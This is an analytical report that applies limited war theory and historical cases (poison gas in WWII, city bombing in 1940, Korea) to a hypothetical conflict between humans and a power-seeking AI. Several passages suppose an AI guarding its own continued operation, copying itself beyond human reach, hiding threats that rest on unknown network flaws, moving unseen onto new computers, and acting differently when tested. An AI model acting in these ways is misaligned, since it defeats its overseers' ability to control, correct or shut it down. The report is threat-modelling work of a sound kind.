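# Limited war theory and tacit restraint as models for contained conflict between humans and AI

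## What limited war theory says and why it might apply to AI

Limited war theory studies how enemies who distrust each other, and who may not be in communication, can fight without one side completely defeating the other. American writers developed most of it in the 1950s and 1960s with the Soviet Union in mind. In a limited war, both sides hold back means, targets or aims that they could use or pursue, whereas in a total war each side tries to disable the other completely. The theory concerns states, but much of its reasoning is general enough to raise the question of whether a conflict with an AI system that gained some power against human wishes could also stop short of one side's complete defeat.

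Limited war theory would apply only to some AI systems. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), confines his analysis to systems that have goals in conflict with human goals, can reason strategically (anticipate what others will decide and plan around it), and have roughly human-level power. A much weaker system could do little harm, and a vastly stronger one would have no reason to bargain. The parties to a conflict could include a single agent, a group of copies or an alliance of different AIs. Goldstein thinks the range of power in which conflict could occur between these extremes is wide, but a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Will AI and humanity go to war* doubts this. If the commenter is right, a fast-improving system might pass through that range before any habit of restraint could form.

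Some writers expect such a conflict to be total. Totschnig (2025), in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, argues that an artificial general intelligence could come to see humans as a threat to its existence and set out to eliminate them. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models the conflict as a game in which humans either trust the AI or strike first, and the AI either cooperates or fights. If the AI's incentive to fight is low enough, the game has two stable outcomes, in which either neither side attacks or both do. Above a certain threshold, only mutual attack is stable. Because each player has just two moves, the game leaves out partial conflict, which is the subject of limited war theory.

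### Korea, nuclear weapons and two kinds of limit

Between the world wars, the British writer Basil Liddell Hart argued that war should be deliberately limited. The idea became a theory after the Korean War of 1950–53, in which the United States fought China without using nuclear weapons and settled for less than victory. The Eisenhower administration then built its defence policy, the "New Look", around the threat of nuclear retaliation. Bernard Brodie in 1954, William Kaufmann in 1956, and Robert Osgood and Henry Kissinger in 1957 objected that a threat to answer a local attack with general nuclear war was hard to believe, and that it left the United States with no sensible response if the Soviet Union ignored it. The economist Thomas Schelling added in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that an enemy who means to defy a threat of all-out retaliation has every incentive to begin with an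 all-out strike.

Osgood emphasized aims. He argued that a war stays limited because the belligerents want something specific that doesn't require their utmost effort and that a settlement can give them. Schelling was more interested in means, such as which weapons the two sides use, where, and against what. A war can be limited in one of these ways but not the other. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* reproduces a passage in which Schelling observed that the fighting in Korea was as fierce as in the world wars and the stakes were high. Restraint consisted of a few specific limitations, and the war was "all out" within them.

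In a conflict with an AI, limits on means look easier to obtain than limits on aims, because neither party has to give up what it wants or even know what the other wants. Each only has to recognise what the other is refraining from and see some advantage in doing the same.

That advantage exists more often than one might think. Schelling treats pure conflict, in which one side's loss is always the other's gain, as a special case that would arise in a war of extermination and hardly anywhere else. In other wars, some outcomes are worse for both sides, so both have an interest in avoiding them. He compares war to a strike, since a successful strike does not bankrupt the employer and the most successful may never take place. In the preface to the 1980 edition, he recalls a visit from John Strachey, a former British defence minister. Strachey had always known that enemies could have common interests,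 but until he read the book he had thought these were separable from the conflict and had not seen that both could be parts of one structure.

The same reasoning explains why an enemy's undamaged property has value to an attacker. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, calls the power to hurt a form of bargaining power, and it works only while there is still something to hurt. Once one side has destroyed a city, the threat of destroying it no longer gives its people a reason to comply. Leverage is what one side can withhold from the other, or the harm it can inflict on it. Schelling notes that coercion needs a victim that can feel pain or has something to lose, so an AI with something to lose could be coerced even if it felt no pain. An AI with goals of its own would presumably value its computing hardware, network access and continued operation as means to those goals. If it could copy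 itself beyond anyone's reach, it would have much less to lose, and humans would have correspondingly less leverage.

### Agreement without communication

Two sides that both want to limit a war must still settle on which limits to observe. They may be unable to discuss this, or may have no reason to believe what the other side says. Schelling proposed that they could use tacit bargaining, in which they reach an understanding through actions and expectations, without an explicit agreement. He tested the idea by giving a set of questionnaire games to what he called an unscientific sample of respondents.

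In the simplest problem, two people each name heads or tails without consulting each other, and both win a prize if they name the same side. There is no logical reason to prefer either side, yet 36 people said heads and 6 said tails. Two people drawn at random from that group would match about three times in four, compared with one in two if everyone tossed a coin.

Schelling then introduced a conflict of interest. If both players say heads, A gets $3 and B gets $2; if both say tails, the prizes are reversed; if they differ, neither gets anything. Of the 22 people in A's position, 16 chose heads. So did 15 of the 22 in B's position, although heads could never bring them the larger prize. Heads was still the better choice for a B, because given what the A's chose, it was worth $1.45 on average and tails 82 cents. Over all possible pairings, the A's average $1.66 and the B's $1.25, which is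 what either would have averaged if everyone had chosen at random. Coordination helped the A's but not the B's as a group, because the B's who chose tails cancelled the gains of those who chose heads.

In another game, two people each claim a share of $100. If the claims add up to no more than $100, both get what they claimed. Otherwise, they get nothing. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50, though a split of $60 and $40 would also work if both players expected it.

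The game closest to war has two commanders at different points on a map. Each wants as much territory as he can get, but also wants to avoid a battle. Without communicating, each must order his troops to occupy a line. If the lines overlap, the troops fight and both sides are worse off. If the lines leave much ground empty between them, the position is unstable and the troops also clash. The commanders avoid a fight only if they choose practically the same line. The map had roads, buildings and a single river. Fourteen people on each side, close to two-thirds of all players, drew their line exactly along the river. The other fifteen drew fourteen different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairings of opponents among them matched. A road would have worked just as well as a boundary, but there were several, and players had no way to tell from the map which one to choose.

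The river, like heads and the even split, is a focal point, which is an option that stands out to both parties, so that each expects the other to expect it. The economist Roger Myerson (2009) explains the idea using game theory in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Many games have several equilibria, and reasoning about payoffs may not single one out. Anything in the players' shared culture, history or surroundings that draws their attention to one equilibrium can then make it rational for everyone to play it.

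Schelling writes that prominence depends on "time and place and who the people are", so a solution that stands out to one player may not stand out to another. Ordinary people lost on a circular plain may head for its centre, but only someone with mathematical training would expect to meet a companion at the centre of gravity of an irregular one. When Schelling asked people where they would meet someone in New York with no prior arrangement, an absolute majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and he remarks that this may be because he found his respondents in New Haven, Connecticut. The games therefore show that people of similar background can coordinate without communicating. They are weaker evidence about people of different backgrounds, and no evidence about a player who is not human.

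The largest doubt about carrying the theory over to AI is probably whether an AI would find the same limits obvious as people do. Human writing covers heads and tails, rivers and the nuclear taboo, so a system trained on it may be able to predict what people will find obvious. But the system may itself treat different limits as obvious. In the simulated crises in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models treated total annihilation, rather than the first use of a nuclear weapon, as the critical threshold.

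### Thresholds and Kahn's ladder

Schelling drew two conclusions about war from the games. First, limits that enemies reach without full communication have to differ in kind from the alternatives, because a difference of degree offers no natural place to stop. "No gas" can work where "some gas" raises questions of how much and against whom. Similarly, the United States credibly limited its help to the French in Indochina to equipment without people. If it had sent a certain number of troops, no one could have inferred a similar limit from that number. Second, the only limit that both sides can recognise may favour one of them, and the other must accept that limit or have none.

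A threshold is a recognisable step in the widening of a conflict at which both sides can stop. It becomes a red line when one side has said or shown that it will respond if the other crosses it. Schelling uses the retreating army in his map game to explain why sides tend to stop at thresholds. If the army falls back to the river, the enemy can believe that it will make a stand there, but if it falls back a mile further, the enemy has no reason to expect it to stop anywhere. A losing side may respect a threshold for a related reason. Once the two sides have broken one limit, they cannot be sure of finding another in time.

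Herman Kahn, a physicist turned strategist at the RAND Corporation, arranged the thresholds in order on an escalation ladder in *On Escalation* (1965). The ladder has 44 rungs, from a mild dispute to all-out war, in seven groups separated by six thresholds. *Managing Crises in the Information Age* (2022), in Georgetown Security Studies Review, lists all the rungs. Rung 1 is an "ostensible crisis", rung 12 a large conventional war, rung 21 a local nuclear war fought as an example, and rung 44 "spasm or insensate war". The "no nuclear use" threshold lies just below rung 21. Another threshold separates attacks outside the enemy's homeland from attacks on it, and the last separates war against military forces from war against cities.

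Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder* also reproduces Kahn's comparison of escalation to an elevator in a department store with seven floors, each with its own options. The comparison distinguishes doing more on the same floor from going up to the next, which people often confuse. For example, Daniel Post, a professor at the US Naval War College, told Prospect that more Russian air sorties in the war in Ukraine would hardly count as escalation, while an attack on NATO supply dumps outside Ukraine would.

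Kahn called the ladder a scenario generator and did not mean it as a forecast. Critics think it is too tidy even for that. Kevin Tebbit, a former head of the British defence ministry, told Prospect that the ladder's flaw was that its user had to assume the opponent had broadly the same rationality. Kahn had seen this problem and drew up a hypothetical Soviet ladder that looks quite different from the American one. In the same article, the historian Beatrice Heuser questions the assumption that the other side will read a signal as its sender meant it. Both objections apply with more force to an AI. No one has yet established what an AI's ladder would look like, or whether its steps would be in the same places.

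### Retaliation, time and control

A side may recognise a limit and still cross it. The usual deterrent is a reply in kind, which does to the violator what the violator did. This has an advantage over a heavier blow partly because it is clearer. When the reply comes in the same place and with the same sort of weapon, the violator can see what the limits still are. Schelling warns that if the retaliator chooses a new place and a new method, the violator may be unable to work out what limits are on offer, and so cannot accept them when striking back. Kahn put retaliation in a different theatre on its own rung of his escalation ladder, number 13, one step above large conventional war.

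Punishment deters only a party that expects to be around for it. Myerson illustrates this with two games played in a row. In the first, two friendly players get 3 points each and two aggressive players get 2 each. If only one is aggressive, the aggressor gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If this game is played alone, aggression always gives a player the higher score. In the second game, mutual friendship gives each player 5, mutual aggression gives each 2, and an aggressor facing a friendly player gets only 4. Mutual friendship and mutual aggression are both stable in this game, so the players can stay friendly until someone attacks and be aggressive from then on. Because the second game is still to come, a player who refrains from attacking in the first gets 3 and then 5, for a total of 8, while one who attacks gets 5 and then 2, for a total of 7.

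Without the second game, restraint disappears. If one side expects to be strong enough next year to ignore the other, it has little to fear from losing the other's goodwill. The other side can foresee this, so it has a reason to strike now. This is a power shift, a change over time in each side's chance of winning. Power shifts are a common cause of commitment problems, in which a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one side cannot trust the other to keep it. Goldstein expects power shifts and commitment problems to be especially severe between humans and AI.

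A government's forces can also break a limit that the government meant to keep. Rung 15 of Kahn's ladder, "barely nuclear war", covers the accidental or unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, and deliberate use that one side passes off as unintended. These look much the same to an opponent, who may respond to an unintended use as if it were deliberate. On the AI side, the equivalent would be a copy or an allied system that broke limits the others were observing. On the human side, it might be any one of many governments and companies.

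Some of this can be prepared beforehand. Schelling recommends keeping channels open and settling who may speak for each side, and he thinks even a one-sided announcement can help. In one of his games, two players had to pick the same letter out of five. One player proposed R before the organiser cut off communication. R was worth $2 to the other player, whose best letter was worth $5, but 8 of the 9 people in that position chose R because it was the only proposal either player had heard. Schelling also argues that a government might refuse to prepare because starting a war looks less dangerous if the war looks easy to contain. A side that relies on fear of escalation may therefore prefer to leave the limits vague. People who hope to deter an AI from seizing power would face the same choice.

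The six conditions below are this report's own arrangement of what the theory says restraint requires. None of these writers presents them as a list.

1. The two sides have a shared interest in limits, because each expects to do better in a contained conflict than in an unlimited one.
2. There is a recognisable line, which stands out to both sides and which each expects the other to notice.
3. Crossings are visible, so that each side can tell when the other has broken the limit.
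4. The injured side can reply in kind, making a violation costly without throwing away the remaining limits.
5. Both sides expect continuing dealings, long enough for the later cost of a violation to outweigh the immediate gain.
6. Each side has control over its own forces, allies or copies, and can hold them to the limit it has accepted.

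## Poison gas in the Second World War

Germany and its main European enemies entered the Second World War expecting to face poison gas. Both sides held large stocks and trained soldiers for gas warfare, but neither adopted gas as a battlefield weapon against the other, even though they fought until Germany collapsed. In most other respects the war was about as close to total as any in modern history.

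The limit on gas was explicit at first. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro's *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994) traces it to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited the first use of chemical weapons, and to pledges that Britain and Germany exchanged when the war began. The United States had not ratified the protocol. Roosevelt still agreed with Churchill that the Allies would use gas only in retaliation, as the historian Richard Overy notes in his 2024 EuropeNow review of Marion Girard Dorsey's book *Holding Their Breath*.

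These promises did not keep gas out of Allied planning. In 1940 Churchill considered using it against a German landing in southern England, which would have been first use. British and American planners considered it for the invasion of France in 1944, and the Allies discussed it again in summer 1945 as a way to reduce casualties in an invasion of Japan. Overy thinks world opinion made the British and American governments hesitate, but they might have used gas if they had thought it necessary.

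### The warnings and whom they protected

The Allies backed the limit with threats. In April 1942 Churchill told Stalin that he would warn Germany and Finland of British retaliation if they used gas against the Soviet Union. A catalogue entry from the Churchill Archives Centre (1942) records that he also offered to send the Soviet Union mustard gas. He gave the warning publicly on 10 May, in *Prime Minister Winston Churchill's Broadcast Report on the War* (Churchill, 1942). He said that Britain would not use gas first but would treat its unprovoked use against the Soviet Union "exactly as if it were used against ourselves", and would then use its air superiority to attack military targets all over Germany with gas.

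A Berlin news agency answered that if Churchill dared to order the use of gas, it would soon be clear who would suffer (Wairarapa Times-Age, *Bluster in Berlin*, 1942). According to the Otago Daily Times' *Gas Warfare* (1943), German radio waited 24 hours and then said that Germany would keep its pledge not to use gas first. Britain renewed its warning in April 1943, after reports that Hitler was preparing to use gas on the Russian front. In June, Roosevelt promised "full and swift retaliation in kind" against any Axis country that used gas. Papers Past's *Gas Warfare* quotes his statement at length.

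Schelling describes the agreement not to use gas as largely tacit, though "not without antecedents". These antecedents were a treaty, an exchange of pledges and several public warnings, all of which specified the same limit. The case is therefore good evidence that bitter enemies can keep to a limit, but weaker evidence that they can arrive at one without putting it into words.

The limit failed elsewhere, as when Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1936. Japan used it in China from 1937, according to the popular reference page *This Day In History*, and continued after Roosevelt (1942), in *Statement by President Roosevelt on June 5, 1942*, threatened to treat such attacks as attacks on the United States. The United States did not carry out the threat. Overy notes in EuropeNow that the Allies wanted solid proof that an enemy had approved gas as a tactic, and did not think they had it for China.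 The British army also had reason to ignore reports of Japanese gas use because, according to Legro, it feared that retaliation would lead Japan to use gas in India, which was vulnerable.

The German state also murdered people with gas on an enormous scale in its extermination camps, so its restraint on the battlefield did not come from a general refusal to kill with gas. The prisoners could not retaliate, and the Allied warnings concerned gas as a weapon of war. The restraint protected those who could retaliate with gas or had an ally willing to do so for them.

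Legro writes that Churchill's promise to Stalin alarmed the British chiefs of staff because they had no way to check a Soviet claim that Germany had used gas. A mistaken report could have committed Britain to a gas war.

### Why the threat of retaliation can be enough

Schelling thinks "no gas" was easier to agree on than "some gas". He lists several rules that the two sides might have adopted instead: gas only against soldiers, only by the defender, only from vehicles or projectiles, or only after a warning. He accepts that some of these might have favoured neither side. But each side could only guess which rule the other would propose, and a failed first attempt might have ruined the chance of agreeing on any limit.

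Churchill and Roosevelt both threatened to gas military objectives, but Roosevelt's list included munition centres and seaports, where civilians lived. Overy writes in EuropeNow that in 1943–44 the Royal Air Force (RAF) drew up plans to smother German cities with gas at the first sign of German use. People in those cities probably could not have recognised any remaining limit.

Much of the reason to respect the line against gas was that the other side might reply with gas. Game theorists model this with a repeated game, in which the same two players face the same choice over and over. The earlier example from Myerson had only two rounds. Here the war lasts for an unknown number of rounds, and in each one both sides choose whether to use gas.

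Each side's payoff in a round depends on both choices:

- T is the payoff for using gas while the other side holds back.
- R is the payoff for each side when both hold back.
- P is the payoff for each side when both use gas.

T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. Each side holds back until the other uses gas, then uses it in every later round. The weight on the future, *w*, is the value now of one point in the next round, and it lies between 0 and 1. It is lower when a side is impatient or thinks the war may end soon.

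A side that always holds back can expect

R + *w*R + *w*²R + … = R / (1 − *w*).

A side that uses gas now gets T once and P from then on:

T + *w*P + *w*²P + … = T + *w*P / (1 − *w*).

Holding back is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *w*) gives R ≥ (1 − *w*)T + *w*P, which rearranges to

***w* ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).**

The numerator is the immediate gain from a violation, and the denominator is how far the violator's payoff falls once the other side starts to retaliate.

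If T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the condition is *w* ≥ 2/4, or one half. These payoffs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for the war. At exactly one half, restraint and violation are each worth 6. If *w* is 0.8, restraint is worth 15 and violation 9. If *w* is 0.2, restraint is worth 3.75 and violation 5.25, so a side does better by using gas.

The weaker the reply, the more weight the violator must place on the future for restraint to be worthwhile. If mutual use harms the violator less, so that P is 2, the required weight rises from one half to two thirds. If the victim cannot reply at all, which was roughly China's position, the violator goes on receiving 5 in every round, and no weight on the future makes restraint worthwhile.

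A reply in kind must also last long enough to deter a violation. If the injured side replied for one round and both then returned to restraint, the violator would gain 2 points now and lose 2 in the next round, so the violation would be worthwhile for any side that discounted the future at all. A reply lasting two rounds would deter a side whose *w* was at least about 0.62. A permanent reply, however, would give up the limit for good.

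The condition also assumes that each side sees every violation and never mistakes an accident for one. Neither was true in the war.

The model also implies that restraint should break down when a side is about to lose, because few rounds remain in which the other side can retaliate. Yet according to Legro, Germany's armed forces became more cautious about gas in early 1945. They gave chemical stocks top priority for scarce transport and moved supplies instead of destroying them, so as not to give the Allies a pretext. Legro cites one historian's suggestion that Hitler may have ordered gas attacks at the end and that officers and officials did not carry out the order. If so, it may be a mistake to model the state as the player, because the officers who would have to release the gas might still expect to have a future after its defeat.

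### Accidents and the culture of armies

Under the strict rule in the model, one use of gas would have ended restraint permanently, and that would have happened in September 1939, when Polish defenders of the Jaslo bridge used mustard gas, killing and injuring several German soldiers. The German military assumed, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered this. The foreign ministry wanted to use the incident for propaganda, but General Halder stopped it.

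The German army was just as forgiving in the summer of 1941, when it received five field reports of Soviet gas attacks. Twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds. Commanders conceded that the Soviets had perhaps dropped a single gas bomb, but otherwise ignored the matter.

The worst accident happened in December 1943, during a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari. A bomb hit the *John Harvey*, an American supply ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs that the Allies had sent in case they needed to retaliate. The gas escaped into the harbour, where many sailors were in the water, and clouds of it drifted over the town. Legro puts the death toll at some 1,000 civilians, as well as soldiers, many of them killed by the contaminated water and air.

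The Allies did not blame Germany for starting a gas war. They imposed censorship and allowed medical reports to describe the injuries only in general terms. When they could no longer keep the secret, they prepared a statement that repeated their policy of using gas only in retaliation. In EuropeNow, Overy explains such secrecy by noting that an enemy who discovered the gas stocks might assume the worst and strike first. Stocks held for retaliation could thus look like preparation for an attack.

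At Anzio in 1944, a German shell hit an Allied depot, and gas drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander quickly told his German counterpart that the release was an accident. The German officer believed him, although he would have been at a disadvantage if the message had been a lie.

Legro doesn't think fear of retaliation is enough to explain all this. His alternative explanation is organisational culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about the right way to fight. If a weapon suits those beliefs, officers plan for it, treat an enemy's accident as deliberate and press for a response. If it doesn't, they tend to accept that accidents were unintended and suppress information that might lead to escalation.

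Gas suited neither the British nor the German army. Many British officers remembered from the First World War how it had complicated the battlefield and brought civilian chemists into their affairs. The RAF was more open to gas but did not want to give up high explosive and incendiary bombs to carry it. German doctrine relied on fast movement and encirclement, and gas equipment would have jammed supply lines. In the model, these drawbacks lower T, the payoff from using gas alone. If T is 3.5 instead of 5, the required weight on the future falls from one half to one fifth. If T is no larger than R, a side will hold back without any threat.

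Some of Legro's evidence fits deterrence equally well. Halder seems to have feared that publicity would start a gas war, and concern for India was a fear of retaliation. Legro's better evidence is from 1944, when India was no longer at risk but the British chiefs of staff still refused to accept that Japan had used gas in China. Their refusal looks more like reluctance to fight with gas than fear of Japanese retaliation.

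### The bombing of cities in 1940

The ability to retaliate was not enough to maintain the limit on bombing cities. Britain and Germany had agreed at the start of the war not to bomb undefended civilians, and each could bomb the other in return, but the agreement lasted about nine months.

On the night of 11–12 May 1940, British aircraft attacked Mönchengladbach in western Germany, possibly by accident. They attacked it again on 14–15 May, along with Aachen, and the British government approved a wider offensive. Germany did not retaliate. Hitler reportedly thought that someone had panicked under the pressure of the battle in France, or that the RAF had acted on its own.

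On the night of 24 August, twelve German bombers overshot aircraft factories and oil refineries about twenty miles east of London and dropped their bombs on the city instead. They did light damage and killed four people. Churchill called for retaliation the next day, and Britain sent about 100 bombers to Berlin. The reprisals that followed ended any hope of restraint.

Legro attributes the difference to the two air forces' priorities. The RAF had built itself around strategic bombing since the First World War. Its chief, Hugh Trenchard, believed that bombing's effect on morale outweighed its material effect by 20 to 1. The German Luftwaffe gave priority to destroying enemy air power and supporting the army. Legro also finds signs that Churchill knew the London raid was unintentional and wanted an excuse to bomb Berlin. In July, Churchill had already asked about bombing the city and set 1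 September as a planning date.

George Quester, whom Legro cites, suggested instead that Churchill bombed Berlin to draw German aircraft away from the RAF's hard-pressed fighter defences. Legro replies that there is little direct evidence for this, and that the fighter force was not yet in its worst trouble. He admits that strategy also partly explains German restraint, since Hitler wanted peace with Britain so he could turn east.

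The limit was also a poor one by Schelling's standard, because it left much more room for argument than "no gas" did. A bomber crew aiming at a factory could easily hit houses, and people on the ground could not see what it had aimed at. Historians still argue over whether Warsaw and Rotterdam, which Germany had bombed earlier, counted as defended cities and were therefore permissible targets.

But perhaps the most serious weakness of the limit on bombing was that Britain had little interest in keeping it. In July 1940 Churchill said that he saw no way to defeat Hitler without "an absolutely devastating, exterminating attack by very heavy bombers". A government that believed this would prefer mutual bombing to mutual restraint (P was larger than R), so the threat of retaliation could not deter it. In the May 1942 broadcast that restated the limit on gas, Churchill also rejected German appeals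 to stop bombing cities and said that Britain could now drop many times the tonnage that Germany could.

This makes the two explanations easier to reconcile. The threat of retaliation deters a side only if it would rather keep the limit than fight without it, and the RAF's beliefs helped persuade Churchill that Britain did not have that preference.

Submarine warfare also supports Legro, on whether forces obey limits that their own leaders want. Hitler had ordered German submarines to follow the rules protecting merchant and passenger ships. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the submarine U-30 sank the British liner *Athenia* and killed 112 people. Its captain had received the orders, but the submarine service had trained its crews to attack shipping aggressively and had not taught them to tell permitted targets from forbidden ones. That December, a British submarine sighted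 the German liner *Bremen* and surfaced to order it to stop, as the rules required, though it could have torpedoed the ship while submerged.

Legro compares four theories of unintended escalation across seven such cases, and only organisational culture fits every outcome. This result is impressive but not decisive, because all the cases come from one war and Legro assessed the cultures already knowing what had happened. The three competing theories also only explain why accidents spread, so he does not test culture against deterrence by the threat of retaliation in kind. In *Cooperation under Fire*, Legro (1995) extends the argument to deliberate decisions and compares it with explanations based on the balance of power and on international norms.

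### An opponent without an army's habits

If the threat of retaliation kept gas off the battlefield, an AI opponent with no military traditions should still hold back whenever the six conditions in the previous section are met. Retaliating in kind would be difficult, however, because gas does not harm computers. An AI might have nothing equivalent to lose, in which case its position would resemble Japan's in China.

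Legro's account supports a less certain prediction. An AI would have no old resentment of a particular weapon, and no generals inclined to explain away an incident like the one at the Jaslo bridge. It would also have nothing like the RAF's long attachment to bombing, unless its training produced one. In the *Athenia* case, the U-boat captain's training conflicted with his orders, which suggests that people should look at what an AI system has practised as well as at its instructions.

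The people fighting an AI would still belong to organisations with preferred ways of fighting. If the AI damaged something by accident, they might treat it as Germany treated the Jaslo attack or as Britain treated the first bombs on London. On Legro's account, their response could depend more on what those organisations were already prepared to do than on what the AI had intended.

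## Lines that held in Korea and signals misread in Vietnam

The limit on poison gas rested on a treaty, pledges and public warnings. In the Korean War, the two sides observed several limits that had no comparable agreement behind them. In a passage that Isegoria reproduces, Schelling lists what each side left alone:

- The United States did not bomb across the Yalu, the river between North Korea and China, or anywhere else in China. It also did not use nuclear weapons.
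- Its enemies did not attack American bases in Japan or, except with shore batteries, American ships at sea. They bombed nothing in South Korea, not even the vital port of Pusan.

The Yalu resembled the river in Schelling's map game. Both sides could see it, and bombing China differed in kind from bombing Korea. The limits also left each side a protected rear area, which could put the other at a disadvantage. A former US Air Force linguist recalls in American Heritage that Soviet, Chinese and North Korean fighters used airfields just north of the river, where American bombers could not attack them, and dashed across to attack American planes.

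Washington used the nuclear limit as leverage. According to Arms Control Wonk (2017), it made nuclear threats to compel China to stop fighting.

Some American restraint in Korea had little to do with the enemy. Rosen (1982), in *Vietnam and the American Theory of Limited War*, notes that in December 1950 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff decided to send no more reinforcements, because they might need them to defend Europe, and to withdraw the troops already in Korea if they could not hold it. The United States would probably have held back some of its forces whatever China did, so the war is weaker evidence for tacit bargaining than Schelling's list suggests.

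### The warning that failed in autumn 1950

China had tried to set another limit before it entered the war. According to a timeline from UC San Diego, Washington ignored Chinese warnings in August 1950. On 15 September, American-led United Nations forces landed at Inchon and cut the North Korean army in two. The United States then had to decide whether to stop at the 38th parallel, which had divided North from South, or advance and unify Korea. On 27 September President Truman allowed an advance through the North unless the Chinese resisted, and on 7 October the United Nations endorsed unification.

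Branislav Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* describes how unconvincing China's warnings looked. China issued statements in government-controlled media and sent somewhat contradictory messages through a diplomatic channel that the Americans distrusted. At one point it said that South Korean troops could cross the parallel as long as American troops did not. American officials also looked for war preparations, but China had not readied Beijing for air raids, mobilised its economy or, as far as they could tell, sent large forces across the Yalu. They concluded that the risk of intervention was negligible.

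By late November, China had moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea, but American commanders still thought that no more than about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced over 440,000 UN troops. The Chinese soldiers had marched by roundabout mountain roads and hid themselves, their animals and their equipment during the day. If a unit had to move in daylight, every man had to stand still when an aircraft appeared, and officers could shoot anyone who disobeyed. On 24 November General Douglas MacArthur launched an offensive that he expected to bring the troops home by Christmas, and the Chinese counter-attack shattered it.

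Schelling found China's secrecy hard to explain. An army that the Americans did not know about could surprise them but not deter them. If China had openly sent a large force early on, the UN Command might have been content with the territory it held and reluctant to fight a second war.

Slantchev argues that China could not make its red line believable without weakening its ability to enforce it. A threat is convincing only if it involves something a bluffer would not do. China could have shown its troops, but American aircraft might then have destroyed them before they fought, and the United States might have prepared a stronger offensive.

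He models this as a game between two sides, here China and the United States. China demands a share of whatever is in dispute. The United States can accept or fight, and if it fights, it can put extra resources into preparation. Only China knows whether it is strong or weak.

Suppose that a strong China would win 80% of the time against an unprepared opponent and 50% of the time against a prepared one. For a weak China, the figures are 30% and 20%. Preparation therefore raises the American chance of winning by 0.3 against a strong China and by 0.1 against a weak one. If preparation costs 0.2 of the value in dispute, it is worth buying only against a strong China. When the United States thinks that China is strong with probability *q*, it prepares if

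0.3*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) > 0.2, or *q* > 0.5.

More generally, if preparation costs *k* and raises the chance of winning by *g* against a strong opponent and *h* against a weak one, the condition is

***q* > (*k* − *h*) / (*g* − *h*).**

With these illustrative numbers, China may get a better settlement by convincing the United States that it is strong, but if the United States fights anyway, China's chance of winning falls from 80% to 50%. In the model, a strong side sometimes makes a large demand that a weak side would not risk. At other times it copies the weak side's modest demand, giving up part of a possible settlement to keep the advantage of surprise. If the modest terms are worse for it than fighting even a prepared opponent, it makes the modest demand partly hoping that the other side will refuse.

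Unexpectedly, feints become rarer as surprise becomes more valuable. If a strong China would win 90% of the time against an unprepared opponent, *g* rises to 0.4 and the United States prepares once *q* passes one third. Because the United States takes precautions on weaker evidence, a strong China has less to gain from looking weak.

Deception also makes it harder for the deceiver to understand its opponent. Once China had encouraged American confidence, it could not treat a confident advance as evidence that the Americans were strong.

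The model fits the events, but that does not prove Chinese leaders reasoned this way. Slantchev acknowledges that he leaves out domestic politics and that war may already have been unavoidable by November. He also cites the historian Chen Jian's view that China wanted a fight. If Chen is right, China had no reason to reveal its army, so the secrecy needs no special explanation.

An AI could face the same difficulty. If its threat depended on an unknown flaw in a computer network, proving that the threat was real might let people repair the flaw. People could not safely assume that an AI was weak because it had not behaved threateningly, especially since some AI systems already behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

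### Why the surprise did not lead to a wider war

China's intervention could have led the United States to attack China itself. *Explaining Limited Conflicts* (Kilgour and Zagare, 2007) uses a game to explain why it did not. A challenger decides whether to disturb the status quo. The defender can give in, reply in kind or escalate across a threshold. If the defender replies in kind, the challenger can leave the conflict at that level or escalate, in which case the defender decides whether to escalate too. Both sides prefer the status quo to a limited conflict, and a limited conflict to an all-out one.

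If the challenger and the defender each knew exactly how far the other would go, they would not fight. Either the challenger would hold back or the defender would give in at once. Limited conflict becomes likely when the challenger is unsure whether the defender will resist.

In Kilgour and Zagare's example, the challenger gets 100 if the defender gives in, 60 if nothing changes and 40 from a limited conflict. If the defender replies in kind with probability *p* and otherwise gives in, a challenge is worth 100(1 − *p*) + 40*p* on average, which is more than 60 as long as *p* is below two thirds.

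Once the defender has replied, the challenger can keep its payoff of 40 or escalate. It gets 45 if it escalates and the defender backs down. If the defender escalates too, a challenger that would rather fight an all-out war than concede gets 25. If the defender escalates with probability *r*, escalating is worth an average of 45(1 − *r*) + 25*r* to this challenger, which is more than 40 only when *r* is below one quarter.

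A conflict can therefore start and stay limited if the challenger expects little resistance, meets more, and concludes that a defender who resisted may well go further. Kilgour and Zagare think this happened in Korea. The UN Command advanced because it thought Chinese intervention unlikely. Within days of the Chinese attack, the US defence secretary, George Marshall, had decided to use political, economic and psychological means to keep the war limited. Kilgour and Zagare, unlike Slantchev, call China's warnings unambiguous, but their explanation holds whether or not the warnings were clear, since a clear warning can still be unconvincing.

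The game shows when a limited conflict is possible, but it can't predict one. Of the 14 stable patterns of play in the example, 8 allow a limited conflict and only one completely rules out escalation. The results also don't cover a challenger that prefers a limited war to the status quo, as Prussia did when it fought Austria in 1866.

The game also requires each side to be able to see when the other crosses a line. Bombers crossing the Yalu would be easy to see, but infantry who hid by day could cross it unnoticed. An AI's move onto new computers could be as hard to see as the infantry's crossing.

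### A secret that both governments kept

On 1 November 1950, swept-wing jets flown by Russian pilots surprised UN aircraft over the Yalu. This began direct combat between American and Soviet forces, which lasted until the war ended in July 1953. A book review in The Washington Times (2003) points out that the US Air Force's official history still suggested in 1983 that the pilots were Chinese.

The historian Kathryn Weathersby told American RadioWorks that Soviet pilots flew planes with Chinese markings, wore Chinese uniforms and had instructions to speak Korean over the radio. They could not fly over territory that UN forces held, where a crash would have exposed them. The Americans soon saw through the disguise because they could hear the pilots speaking Russian. Yet the US government also kept the secret until it declassified a wave of intelligence documents about half a century later,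 according to Lawfare.

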